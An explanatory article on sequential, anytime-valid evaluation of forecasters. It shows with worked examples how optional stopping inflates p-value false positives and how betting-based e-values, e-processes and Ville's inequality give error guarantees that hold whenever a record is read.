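# Sequential and anytime-valid testing of forecasters as their records accumulate

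## Why does it matter when a forecaster's record is read?

Sequential testing of forecasters is a branch of statistics for evaluating predictions that arrive one at a time. A weather service issues a chance of rain every morning, an economist estimates the probability of a recession each quarter, and some researchers predict how the next AI model will behave before its developer releases it. The record keeps growing after someone first asks whether the forecaster has any skill, and the evidence of skill looks stronger on some days than on others.

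Most textbook tests are reliable only if someone fixes the length of the record before the first prediction, which rarely happens with public forecasters. People choose when to quote a record, often without meaning to mislead, and that choice alone can make luck look like a significant result. A test is *anytime-valid* if its guarantee against error holds no matter when or why people read the record.

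### Forecasts, baselines and scores

A forecaster can be a person, a model or a fixed procedure, as long as the predictions come before anyone knows the outcomes. The *record* is the dated list of those predictions and their outcomes, including the misses. A list of hits alone provides almost no evidence, because anyone who predicts often enough will get some right.

Even a complete record means little without a *baseline*, a simple forecast that a skilled forecaster should beat. In a desert, someone who predicts a dry day every day will nearly always be right, but so will the rule "tomorrow will be like today". For other questions, the natural baseline may be a coin flip or the historical average.

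Many forecasters state probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades such a forecast by turning the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. A baseline that always states 50% scores 0.25 either way.

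The Brier score is *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 80% and states 80% expects 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected score to 0.20, and so does hedging down to 60%. In general, if an event has probability π and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

$$\pi(1-\pi) + (p-\pi)^2,$$

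and only the second term is in the forecaster's hands. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, note that a proper rule grades two qualities at once: calibration (events given 80% should happen about 80% of the time) and sharpness (the stated probabilities should sit as near to 0 or 1 as the facts allow). They also warn that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, which is a good reason to settle on one before the outcomes come in.

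### What a p-value promises

A forecaster can beat a baseline for a while by luck, and significance tests help guard against mistaking that luck for skill. The analyst starts from a *null hypothesis*, the claim to discredit, such as "this forecaster's calls are no better than coin flips". The *p-value* is the probability of a record at least as good as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If a forecaster makes 20 calls, they can turn out right or wrong in 1,048,576 ways, all equally likely for a guesser. Of those, 21,700 contain 15 or more correct calls, so the p-value for a record of 15 correct out of 20 is 21,700 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.021.

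By convention, analysts declare skill, or "significance", when the p-value is 0.05 or less. The rule's *false-positive rate* is the chance that it credits skill to a forecaster who has none, and a valid p-value keeps that rate at or below 5%. The rate describes how the rule performs over repeated use. People often mistake it for the probability that a particular forecaster is guessing. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of ten years of argument over statistical inference, gives the example of a trial with a p-value of 0.034, which does not mean there is a 97% chance that the treatment works.

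Patra and Jha also note that the 5% figure holds for an ordinary p-value only if the people collecting the data followed the plan that the calculation assumes, including when to stop. A live forecasting record has no end fixed in advance. Robbins (1952) wrote in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* that, until recently, statistical theory had dealt only with samples whose size the experimenter fixed completely in advance. He attributed this partly to the difficulty of the mathematics and partly to the habit of consulting the statistician, if at all, after the experiment was over.

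### Twenty calls from a guesser

A forecaster with no skill might make up to 20 calls, each with a 50% chance of being right. After every call, the forecaster calculates the one-sided p-value (one-sided because only unusually good records count) and, the first time it is 0.05 or less, stops and claims to have skill. This is *optional stopping*, which means using the results so far to decide when to stop and report. Each calculation is correct for a record of that length.

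Four straight hits are not enough, since a guesser manages them one time in 16. A guesser manages five straight hits one time in 32, so the earliest possible claim comes at 5 of 5. If a guesser misses one of the first five calls, the next opportunity comes at 7 of 8, then at 9 of 11, 10 of 13, 12 of 16 and 13 of 18.

| Record at the moment of the claim | p-value at that moment | Chance that the claim comes here | Running total |
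|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.031 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 7 of 8 | 0.035 | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| 9 of 11 | 0.033 | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| 10 of 13 | 0.046 | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| 12 of 16 | 0.038 | 0.9% | 8.8% |
| 13 of 18 | 0.048 | 1.1% | 9.9% |

The row for 7 of 8 shows how the counting works. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight calls, eight contain exactly one miss. In three of those, the miss falls at call 6, 7 or 8, after the forecaster has already stopped at 5 of 5. That leaves five sequences, or 2.0%. The later rows are counted the same way, leaving out every sequence that has already ended in a claim.

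A forecaster who is only guessing has about a 9.9% chance of being able to announce a significant record at some point within 20 calls. A single test at call 20 would require 15 correct, and a guesser would pass it 2.1% of the time. That rate is below 5% because hits come in whole numbers, and 14 of 20 already has a p-value of 0.058.

The false claims also look impressive. Their average hit rate on the day of the announcement is 86%, from people whose true rate is 50%. If the claimants had to continue until their twentieth call, about four in five would no longer qualify. Stopping at 20 is also arbitrary. A twenty-first call gives one more chance to qualify, with 15 correct out of 21, and raises the total to 10.5%, and further calls can only add to it.

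### How far the error grows

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe put numbers on this in 1969. They took data with no real effect in them, applied a 5% test after every new observation, and worked out the chance of at least one significant result along the way. Their tests were two-sided, so that surprisingly bad records counted as well as good ones. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints some of the results:

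| Number of tests | False positives, normally distributed measurements | False positives, coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% (nominal) |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

Coin flips fare better because a count of heads allows only certain p-values. A two-sided test cannot reach 0.05 before the sixth flip, and after most later flips, a test at the nearest available threshold has less than a 5% chance of rejecting a fair coin. Brier score differences can take many values, so the middle column is probably the closer guide for a forecaster who states varied probabilities.

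Later simulations support these figures. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) describes a simulation of the coin-flip case with 10,000 runs for each record length. The false positive rate was about 10% by flip 20, 23% by flip 100 and 26% by flip 150. Patra and Jha simulated 20,000 controlled trials of a reading app with no effect, checking the results after every ten pupils per group until each group had 1,000. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false positive in 19.5% of trials within ten looks and in 37.6% by the end, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end. Patra and Jha's results closely match the 1969 figures, even though each look added ten pupils per group instead of a single observation. With evenly spaced looks, the error rate depends on the number of looks, and collecting more data between them does not lower it.

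In 1974, Klim McPherson showed medical researchers in plain language that looking at a trial's results ten times without adjustment raises a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

Ten separate tests would produce at least one false positive more often than that, about 40% of the time. Successive looks at one growing record share most of their data, so a record that was unremarkable at call 50 will probably be unremarkable at call 51. This overlap slows the rise in the chance of a false positive, but with enough looks the chance still approaches 100%. If someone reads a guesser's record only at call 100, call 10,000, call 1,000,000 and so on, the calls from before the previous reading make up only 1% of the total each time. They hardly affect the result, so each reading has a nearly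 independent 5% chance of a false positive. If the readings continue indefinitely, one will eventually give a false positive, and extra readings in between only add more chances.

The *law of the iterated logarithm* describes the same effect exactly. Write $S_n$ for the number of correct calls a guesser has made after $n$ calls. Erdős (1942), in *On the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*, credits A. Khintchine and A. Kolmogoroff with the theorem, which for coin flips amounts to

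$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{S_n - n/2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}\,\log\log n}} = 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The numerator is the guesser's surplus, the number of hits beyond half of the n guesses. Its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies by luck, is √n/2. Measured in standard deviations, the surplus keeps returning forever to roughly √(2 log log n), which grows without limit. An ordinary significance threshold stays fixed, at 1.645 standard deviations for a one-sided 5% test in a long record. The guesser is therefore certain to cross it eventually, and would also cross a threshold set at one in a million.

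The growth is extremely slow, however. The expression √(2 log log n) passes 1.645 at about call 48 but does not reach 3 until n is around 10³⁹. The statistician I. J. Good, in a passage that Science 2.0 reproduces, accepted that p-values let a statistician cheat by claiming at a suitable moment that "he has a train to catch". But he thought the objection was more theoretical than practical, because a statistician would have to sample for billions of years to be reasonably sure of reaching three standard deviations. His point is fair for that threshold, but at the 5% level more than a fifth of coin-flip records give a false positive within the first hundred calls.

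Most evaluations of forecasters compare two sets of probabilities, and Henzi and Ziegel simulated such a comparison. For each of 600 events, two forecasters stated probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The true probability was exactly halfway between them, so neither forecaster had an advantage on the Brier score. The analyst then ran a one-sided t-test, which divides the average score difference by its standard error, to see whether one forecaster had beaten the other. When the analyst could also stop after 150, 300 or 450 events on seeing a significant difference, the difference was significant at the 5% level in 12% of the simulations. The highest rate they report is 15%. The excess over 5% depended on the number of opportunities to stop and not on the number of events, so a longer record gave no protection.

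A quarterly review produces three interim looks in a single year. Henzi and Ziegel believe that optional stopping is common in forecast evaluation. They point out that it can happen even when nobody is watching a live record, because researchers often try a method on a small, manageable part of an old dataset and run the full analysis only if the first results are promising.

### Who does the stopping

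The person who chooses the moment need not be the forecaster, and the remedy depends on who it is.

A forecaster who quits while ahead leaves no later calls to check. The false claims at 5 of 5 or 7 of 8 would mostly have disappeared by call 20 if the forecaster had continued. In many tests of psychic powers, according to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *optional starting / optional stopping*, the subject may start or stop at will, and the experimenters record the warm-up guesses but count them only if they look good. A guesser has a 3.1% chance of getting the first five calls right, but one who can relabel earlier calls as practice has about a 25% chance of getting five straight hits somewhere among 20 calls.

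A publicist, who may be an employer, a journalist or an admirer, chooses the day on which to quote a forecaster's record but has no control over the calls, which continue regardless. Suppose the publicist waits for a p-value of 0.05 or less. As before, a guesser's first 20 calls will produce one 9.9% of the time, and this is the risk for a reader who sees only the announcement. A publicist who looks back over the whole year can quote the single most flattering day. But the later calls still exist, so a reader who gets the full list and tests it at a date chosen without regard to the results, such as the end of the year, has an ordinary valid p-value whatever the publicist did. The reader does need to know that nobody's reaction to the results affected how many calls the list contains.

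Funders, editors and managers decide which forecasting projects get another round, and they naturally favour the promising ones. Ludbrook describes a laboratory version of this, in which investigators find that the result of a first round of experiments is not quite significant, do a few more, and continue until they reach a p-value of 0.05 or give up. They were surprised when he objected. Few of them can have thought of it as cheating, and gathering more data when a result is unclear would be sensible if the p-value accounted for it.

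In an example from *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026), researchers test a treatment on 50 patients and get a p-value of 0.1, which is promising but not conclusive. Their boss therefore pays for 30 more patients. The researchers now have no straightforward way to report an ordinary p-value for all the data. Recalculating with all 80 patients gives a wrong answer, because the calculation assumes there would have been 80 patients whatever the first 50 showed. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values from separate studies, fails for a similar reason. It requires the analyst to combine both batches whatever the first one shows, but there would have been no second batch if the first had been discouraging.

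The 5% is a limit on the total chance of a false claim. If a test uses the full 5% on the first batch, any further route to a claim takes the total over the limit. Suppose a project plans 13 calls and will declare skill if 10 or more are correct (p-value 0.046). If the forecaster gets exactly 9 right, the funder will pay for five more calls and accept 13 correct out of 18 (p-value 0.048). Each threshold on its own satisfies the 5% rule. A guesser has a 4.6% chance of getting 10 or more of the first 13 right. Another 8.7% of guessers get exactly 9, and 19% of those get at least four of the five extra calls right. Together, the two routes give a guesser a 6.3% chance of being declared skilled.

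### The extension that never happened

Now suppose that the forecaster in this project gets 10 of the first 13 right. The funder's offer never comes into play, the record ends where planned, and the forecaster reports a p-value of 0.046. That p-value is still invalid, because the rule in force was to make the claim at 10 of 13, or to get five more calls at 9 of 13 and make the claim at 13 of 18. Under that rule, someone who is only guessing would make the claim 6.3% of the time. The additional risk comes from the chance that a guesser gets 9 of the first 13 right and then reaches 13 of 18, which could have happened to this forecaster with slightly worse luck.

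In a second version of Chugg and colleagues' medical story, the researchers tell the boss only that the result is promising, and he asks for 30 more patients. Then he learns that the p-value is 0.1 and cancels the extension, so the trial ends at 50 patients as planned. If the original p-value already used its full allowed false-positive rate, it is still invalid, because the trial would have run to 80 patients had the first 50 given a different result.

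Many people find it absurd that the value of the 13 calls as evidence should depend on a decision the funder never had to make. A defender of p-values can correctly answer that a false-positive rate belongs to a procedure, and a procedure includes its responses to results that did not occur, just as the odds of a lottery depend on the tickets that lost. But anyone reading the record then needs to know what those responses would have been. Chugg and colleagues call the dependence "disturbing" because nobody can usually know this. A clinical trial at least has a written protocol. The funder of a forecasting project may have no idea what a result of 9 of 13 would have prompted, and a newspaper has no policy on which week's record it would have quoted.

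To use an ordinary p-value, a reader of a public record needs to know the stopping rule, which in most cases nobody wrote down. One response is to use Bayesian methods, which base conclusions on the observed data and give up the long-run error rate as the standard of evidence. Another is to keep the error rate but replace p-values with *e-values*, which come from betting against the null hypothesis as the outcomes arrive. E-values can support an error-rate guarantee that holds under every stopping rule, so the reader does not need to know which one was used.

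## How does betting against a claim give evidence that can be read at any time?

If a forecaster's calls are no better than coin flips, nobody can expect to profit by backing them at even odds. If someone backs them and multiplies their money many times over, that is evidence of skill, no matter who chose when to count the money. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2021) proposes that statisticians report evidence by betting against the null hypothesis and stating the factor by which their money has grown. He suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

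The money can be imaginary, since the purpose of betting is only to test the claim. But the bettor must declare each bet before seeing the outcome.

### The game, one call at a time

The bettor is usually the analyst testing the record. In the game below, the null hypothesis is that each call has at most a 50% chance of being right, whatever happened on earlier calls.

1. The bettor starts with a capital of 1.
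2. Before each outcome, the bettor chooses a *stake* λ, the fraction of the current capital to bet on the forecaster being right. The choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.
3. The bet is at even odds, so a hit multiplies the capital by 1 + λ and a miss multiplies it by 1 − λ.
4. The bettor carries the whole capital into the next round. Borrowing and adding new money are both against the rules, so the capital never falls below zero.

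After n calls the capital is

$$K_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda_t x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is +1 for a hit and −1 for a miss. For a guesser, the expected factor in each round is ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the forecaster is worse than a guesser, the expected factor is below 1. No choice of stakes gives the bettor an advantage while the null hypothesis is true.

The record of 13 correct calls out of 18 has an ordinary p-value of 0.048. With a constant stake of 0.4, each hit multiplies the capital by 1.4 and each miss by 0.6. The final capital is 1.4¹³ × 0.6⁵, or about 6.2, regardless of the order of the hits and misses.

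Here the bettor backs the forecaster, so a large capital is evidence in the forecaster's favour. A bettor can also bet against the forecaster. Shafer imagines a sceptic who doubts a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, what to predict. Each day the sceptic buys a bet at the price implied by the forecaster's probabilities, never risking more than the capital so far. If 1 dollar has become 1,000 after a year or two, the forecaster's probabilities are in serious doubt. The sceptic does not need to know what the forecaster will predict next week, or even whether there will be a forecast.

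### E-values and e-processes

An *e-value* is the realised value of a nonnegative statistic whose expectation is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Large e-values are evidence against the null. The capital after any number of rounds of the game chosen in advance is an e-value.

Testing a growing record requires a stronger tool, an *e-process*, which is a running sequence of evidence whose value at any *stopping time* is an e-value. A stopping time comes from a rule that uses only what has happened so far, such as "stop at call 20", "stop when the capital passes 6" or "stop when the p-value falls below 0.05".

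The capital in the betting game is an e-process, for a simple reason. Write $B_t$ for the factor in round t. Under the null hypothesis its expectation is at most 1 given the past, so

$$\mathbb{E}[K_t \mid \text{past}] = K_{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[B_t \mid \text{past}] \le K_{t-1}.$$

Each round leaves the expected capital unchanged or lowers it. Stopping early has the same effect as staking 0 from then on, which the rules allow because the decision to stop, like a stake, depends only on the past. The expected capital at the moment of stopping is therefore at most 1. Since the capital is never negative, this is true even for stopping rules that set no limit on the number of calls.

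The proof needs each factor to be fair *given the past*, and the bettor must multiply the factors. As Chugg and colleagues stress, a sequence of separate e-values is not in general an e-process. Suppose a bettor stakes 1 on the first call and reports the result, which is 2 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The bettor then stakes a new 1 on the second call and reports that result alone. Each report is an e-value. But a bettor who stops after a hit on the first call, and otherwise goes on to the second, has an expected report of 1.5. This exceeds 1 because the bettor replaces the lost stake with new money and leaves the loss out of the second report.

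Some null hypotheses allow many possible explanations of the data. Chugg and colleagues describe an e-process for such a hypothesis as the lowest capital among many games, one against each explanation, all played on the same outcomes. One game is enough to test the claim that a forecaster is no better than coin flips. That claim covers every hit rate up to 50%, but a bet on the forecaster that is fair at 50% is unfavourable at any lower rate.

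### Ville's inequality

Under the null hypothesis, the capital will probably never become large. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that for any α between 0 and 1,

$$P\left(K_n \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

To prove the bound, suppose the bettor stops the first time the capital reaches 1/α, or at call N if that comes sooner. The expected capital at that moment is at most 1. The capital is at least 1/α if it reached that threshold by call N, and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is at least 1/α times the probability of reaching the threshold by call N. That probability is therefore at most α. The bound is the same for every N, so it also holds for a record that never ends. The step from an expectation to a probability is *Markov's inequality*, by which a nonnegative quantity with an average of at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

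For a 5% error rate, the threshold is 20. With a stake of 0.4, a guesser's backer has about a 1.5% chance of reaching the threshold within 20 calls, compared with 9.9% for repeated p-values. The backer can reach it on the ninth call at the earliest, after nine straight hits. The backer's chance rises with more calls but cannot pass 5%, even if the calls continue forever.

The bound is close to the true probability in this game. A hit multiplies the capital by 1.4, so the capital is between 20 and 28 when it first crosses the threshold. The capital of bettors who never cross shrinks towards zero, so the average of 1 must come entirely from those who do. At least one bettor in 28, or 3.6%, must therefore cross.

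### Thirteen right out of eighteen

The record would pass an ordinary 5% test, but a capital of 6.2 is far short of 20. Another constant stake would have helped little, since even the best one in hindsight, 0.44, would have given a final capital of 6.3. At a stake of 0.4, the forecaster would need 15 correct calls out of 18 for the capital to finish above 20, and it would then be 34.

A single all-or-nothing bet explains the gap. Before the first call, the bettor could put all the capital on "at least 13 of the next 18 will be right". A guesser would succeed with probability 0.048, so the fair payout is 1/0.048, or about 21. The p-value corresponds to this payout, but only someone who already knew the score would have chosen 13. Shafer remarks that pretending to have made that bet would be cheating. A bettor who had chosen 13 in advance would have received nothing for 12 right out of 18,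 while the stake of 0.4 would still have left a capital of 2.6.

The higher threshold somewhat reduces the power to detect real skill, but it resolves the case of the funder who offered five more calls when the forecaster had 9 of 13 right. The capital is then 2.7. If four of the five extra calls are right, it grows by a factor of 2.3 to 6.2, the same as if 18 calls had been planned from the start. If the forecaster instead gets 10 of the first 13 right and the project stops there, the capital is also about 6.2, and the unused offer doesn't affect it.

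### Choosing the stakes

Any stakes chosen in advance of the outcomes keep the error rate below 5%. They differ greatly in how quickly they reveal skill.

A bettor who reinvests should maximise the *growth rate*, the expected logarithm of the factor by which one bet multiplies the capital. This is the standard rule, which the engineer John L. Kelly Jr. gave in 1956. Capital multiplies from round to round, so its logarithm adds up, and the law of large numbers applies to the logarithm. Maximising the expected capital instead would mean staking everything on every call. With a forecaster who is right 70% of the time, that gives an expected capital of 1.4¹⁸, or about 427, after 18 calls, but a single miss leaves the bettor with nothing, and more than 99.8% of such records contain one. Shafer quotes Kelly's one exception, a gambler whose wife allows him a dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest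 his winnings, and who should therefore maximise his expected capital.

For a forecaster with hit rate p, the growth rate is

$$g(\lambda) = p\log(1+\lambda) + (1-p)\log(1-\lambda),$$

and it is highest at λ = 2p − 1. A stake of 0.4 is therefore right for a hit rate of 70%, with a growth rate of 0.082, or about 8.6% per call. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, show that the average time to reach a threshold is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the growth rate. For a threshold of 20, this gives the following figures:

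| Stake | Capital after 13 of 18 | Calls to reach 20 if the hit rate is 70% | Calls to reach 20 if the hit rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | about 49 | about 149 |
| 0.4 | 6.2 | about 36 | capital tends to shrink |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | about 55 | capital tends to shrink |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | capital tends to shrink | capital tends to shrink |

Betting too much is worse than betting too little. A bettor who stakes 40% of their money each time on a forecaster with a 60% hit rate will slowly lose money, even though the forecaster has skill.

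Each stake also implies a rival hypothesis. The capital of 6.2 is a *likelihood ratio*, meaning that a forecaster with a 70% hit rate is 6.2 times as likely as a guesser to produce this record. Shafer recommends calculating in advance what the bet would achieve if the rival hypothesis were true, which he calls the *implied target*. For 18 calls at a stake of 0.4, the target is e to the power 18 × 0.082, or about 4.4. The forecaster beat the target, but a reader could have known before the first call that 18 calls would probably not be enough to reach 20.

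The record in the bottom row of the table is significant at the 5% level, but the bettor still loses money. This happens because a stake of 0.8 corresponds to a hit rate of 90%, and a guesser is more likely than a 90% forecaster to get 13 out of 18. An earlier version of Shafer's paper, *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), gives a more extreme example with normally distributed measurements. The p-value is 0.0495 and the implied target is 939, but the bettor ends with 0.48.

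Low capital does not show that the null hypothesis is true. The bettor may have chosen a poor bet, and someone who always stakes 0 will finish with 1 however good the forecaster is. High capital does not prove the rival hypothesis either. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this with random number generators that Ryabko and Monarev tested in 2005 by compressing the output with programs such as zip. Truly random bits rarely compress, and a saving of 10 bits corresponds to an e-value of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That is strong evidence against randomness, but it does not show that zip describes how the generator works.

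### When nobody knows the hit rate

An analyst who cannot guess the hit rate can divide the initial capital among several stakes and bet each share separately. The total is an average of e-processes, which is itself an e-process. This *method of mixtures* goes back to Ville. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, stress that the weights describe only how the bettor has divided the money and need not express anyone's beliefs.

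Suppose the bettor spreads the capital evenly over all hit rates from 50% to 100%, which means all stakes from 0 to 1. After 13 correct calls out of 18, the total is

$$2\int_{1/2}^{1} (2\theta)^{13}\,\bigl(2(1-\theta)\bigr)^{5}\,d\theta \approx 3.1.$$

This is about half of what the best constant stake would have earned, but the bettor has some money on the true hit rate, whatever it is. If the forecaster's hit rate were 60%, this bettor would eventually become rich, while one who always staked 0.4 would slowly be ruined.

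A mixture also adapts to the record, because shares with successful stakes grow and come to dominate the total. The mixture therefore behaves like a single bettor who keeps revising one stake. In this example the stake starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.56 if the first call is right or falls to 0.33 if it is wrong. An analyst can also set the stake directly from the hit rate so far, provided that each outcome affects only later stakes. The guarantee would fail if the analyst estimated the best stake from the whole record and then applied it from the first call.

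The range of the mixture should match the claim under test. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) tests whether a coin is fair by spreading the capital over all rates from 0 to 100%. Applied to 13 hits out of 18, its formula gives a capital of only 1.6, because half the money was bet on hit rates below 50%. The formula also tests a narrower null hypothesis, that the hit rate is exactly 50%. Bets on misses can make money from an incompetent forecaster, so a large capital would show only that the hit rate differs from 50%.

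### Current capital and peak capital

Evidence from betting can disappear as the betting continues. Shafer, Shen and colleagues simulated 10,000 tosses of a biased coin that came up heads about 63% of the time, with a bettor who always staked half of the current capital on heads. At that frequency the growth rate is zero, so the capital swung wildly. It peaked at 7.3 × 10¹⁵ and ended at 2.2. A reader who saw only the final figure would have missed overwhelming evidence that the coin was not fair.

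A bettor's current capital is an e-value, but its peak so far is not. A bettor who starts with 1 and stakes everything on each of two calls by a guesser reaches a peak of 1 if the first call is wrong, 2 if only the first is right and 4 if both are right. These outcomes have probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, so the expected peak is 2, while an e-value's expectation can be at most 1. With n calls, the expected peak is 1 + n/2, which grows without limit.

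However, Ville's inequality implies that 1 divided by the peak capital is a valid p-value whenever it is read. An analyst who chose a 5% level before the first call can therefore claim skill once the capital has reached 20, even if it has since fallen to 2.

Shafer, Shen and colleagues warn that such a p-value is legitimate only if the experimenter would have reported some figure even if the record had been disappointing. The figure can be one chosen for effect.

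To turn a peak back into an e-value, the analyst can use an *adjuster*, a formula that shrinks it. Dawid, de Rooij and colleagues (2010), in *Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability*, prove that an increasing function F works if and only if

$$\int_1^\infty \frac{F(y)}{y^2}\,dy \le 1.$$

The function √y/2 just meets the condition. It turns a peak of 100 into an e-value of 5 and a peak of 10,000 into 50.

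The adjuster corresponds to a real betting strategy in which the bettor takes profits as the capital grows. At the start, the bettor divides the capital into many small accounts and gives each one a target. The bettor places the original bets with each account until the original strategy's capital reaches that account's target, then stops betting with the account and keeps the money. For the adjuster √y/2, half the capital is never bet, 45% is in accounts with targets between 1 and 100, and the last 5% is in accounts with higher targets. If the original strategy's capital rises from 1 to a peak of 100 and then falls to zero, the bettor loses the last 5% but keeps the 0.5 that was never bet and 4.5 from the accounts that reached their targets, for a total of 5.

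Other adjusters keep more of a very high peak and less of a modest one. Shafer, Shen and colleagues used 0.1 × y^0.9, which preserved 1.9 × 10¹³ of the peak in their simulation but would turn a peak of 10 into 0.8. The analyst has to choose the adjuster before the betting starts. Dawid and colleagues also suggest splitting the money, so that some continues with the original bets and the rest buys insurance. If half goes to each and the adjuster is √y/2, a record that peaked at 100 and now stands at 30 is worth at least 15 + 2.5 = 17.5. *Probability-free pricing of adjusted American lookbacks* (2011) treats this as a finance problem in which an investor pays a modest premium to avoid losing most of a past gain.

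The guarantee of an e-process covers stopping decisions based on the information used for the bets. It can fail if the bets use only a summary of the data and the person deciding when to stop has seen more. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) shows that applying an adjuster to the peak also fixes this problem, and establishes how much of the resulting loss of evidence is unavoidable.

### Combining e-values

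Two rules cover most cases of combining e-values. An analyst can multiply them if each one is valid given the results before it, or average them if they may depend on each other in unknown ways.

Multiplying the scores from successive bets amounts to reinvesting the winnings from each bet in the next. This works for independent experiments and also when the decision to run another experiment depends on earlier results. In the funder's project, multiplying 2.7 from the first 13 calls by 2.3 from the next five gave 6.2.

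Suppose instead that two analysts study the same 18 calls, one with a stake of 0.4 and the other with a stake of 0.2. Their e-values are 6.2 and 3.5. Multiplying these is invalid because it counts the same 13 hits twice, and the product, 21.6, is apparently enough to declare skill. Their average, 4.8, is valid because it is what a bettor would have after splitting the money equally between the two analysts' stakes.

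Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, prove that averaging is the best way to combine e-values when nothing is known about their dependence. Any other rule that treats the e-values alike and always produces an e-value can exceed the average only when its own result is 1 or less, which is no evidence. Averaging also suits a batch of outcomes that arrive together and share a common cause, such as several predictions about one AI model.

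Averaging also accounts for failed attempts. In Shafer's example, a scientist tries 20 slightly different chemicals and only the last has an effect that is significant at 5%. In betting terms, she staked 1 dollar on each of 20 all-or-nothing bets, lost the first 19 and got 20 dollars back from the last. She ended with as much money as she staked, a factor of 1. Shafer adds that this may be unfair if the first 19 results were promising. If she had made bets that could also pay intermediate amounts, and reinvested the money each time, 20 factors slightly above 1 could have multiplied to a substantial one.

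### Converting p-values to e-values

Many past results exist only as p-values. The inverse of a p-value is not an e-value, because its expectation under the null hypothesis is infinite. A *calibrator* shrinks the inverse enough to bring the expectation down to 1. Vovk and Wang show that a decreasing function works if the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. Their examples include the family κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1, and its average over κ. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* recommends 1/√p − 1, only because it is easy to remember.

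| Calibrator | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√p − 1 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 30.6 |
| κp^(κ−1) with κ = ½ | 2.2 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Average over κ | 1.8 | 4.5 | 20.8 |

A p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence by any of these formulas. Analysts sometimes choose the κ that gives the highest result for the p-value they have seen. This produces the *Vovk–Sellke bound*, which is about 2.5 for p = 0.05. Vovk and Wang point out that the bound is not an e-value, because the analyst chose κ after seeing the p-value.

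A calibrator cannot repair an invalid p-value. For 13 out of 18, the formula 1/√p − 1 gives 3.6, which is valid only if someone planned 18 calls in advance. If the forecaster stopped there because the p-value had just dropped below 0.05, the 3.6 is invalid, but the bettor's 6.2 still holds. Chugg and colleagues note that converted e-values usually grow much more slowly than e-values designed for the problem.

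Vovk and Wang prove that the single best way to convert an e-value e into a p-value is to take 1/e, capped at 1. A capital of 6.2 therefore becomes a p-value of 0.16.

### Old mathematics with new names

Ville introduced betting processes of this kind into probability theory in his 1939 thesis, under the name *martingales*, as a way to test probabilities by trying to win money betting against them. According to Shafer, Shen and colleagues, Joseph Doob took up martingales in the 1940s as a technical tool, and the idea that they measure evidence received much less attention. In the same decade, Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed sequential analysis, which follows a likelihood ratio as the data arrive. They used it to decide whether to accept or reject a hypothesis, and did not propose reading the ratio itself as evidence.

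Herbert Robbins later developed more sequential methods with Darling, Siegmund and Lai. These included tests that are certain to detect a false null hypothesis eventually, and *confidence sequences*, ranges of plausible values that are updated as data arrive and hold at all times at once. Ramdas and colleagues report that this work remained a small niche until about 2017, when several general methods for complicated null hypotheses appeared at almost the same time. Shafer presented *Testing by betting* to the Royal Statistical Society in September 2020. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) describe the terms "e-value" and "e-process" as only about five years old, although the objects had been in the literature for most of a century.

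### Choosing the significance level afterwards

Classical testing also requires an analyst to choose the significance level before seeing the data, a requirement that recent theory removes. In practice, someone who planned to test at 5% and finds a p-value of 0.008 will usually report significance at the 1% level.

One way to measure the effect of this habit is to score each false claim as 1 divided by its announced level, so that a false claim at 5% scores 20 and one at 1% scores 100. If the null hypothesis is true, a valid test at any single fixed level has an average score of at most 1. An analyst who announces the strictest of 5%, 1% and 0.1% that the p-value allows has an average score of 0.04 × 20 + 0.009 × 100 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2.7, so the announced levels make the claims look considerably safer than they are.

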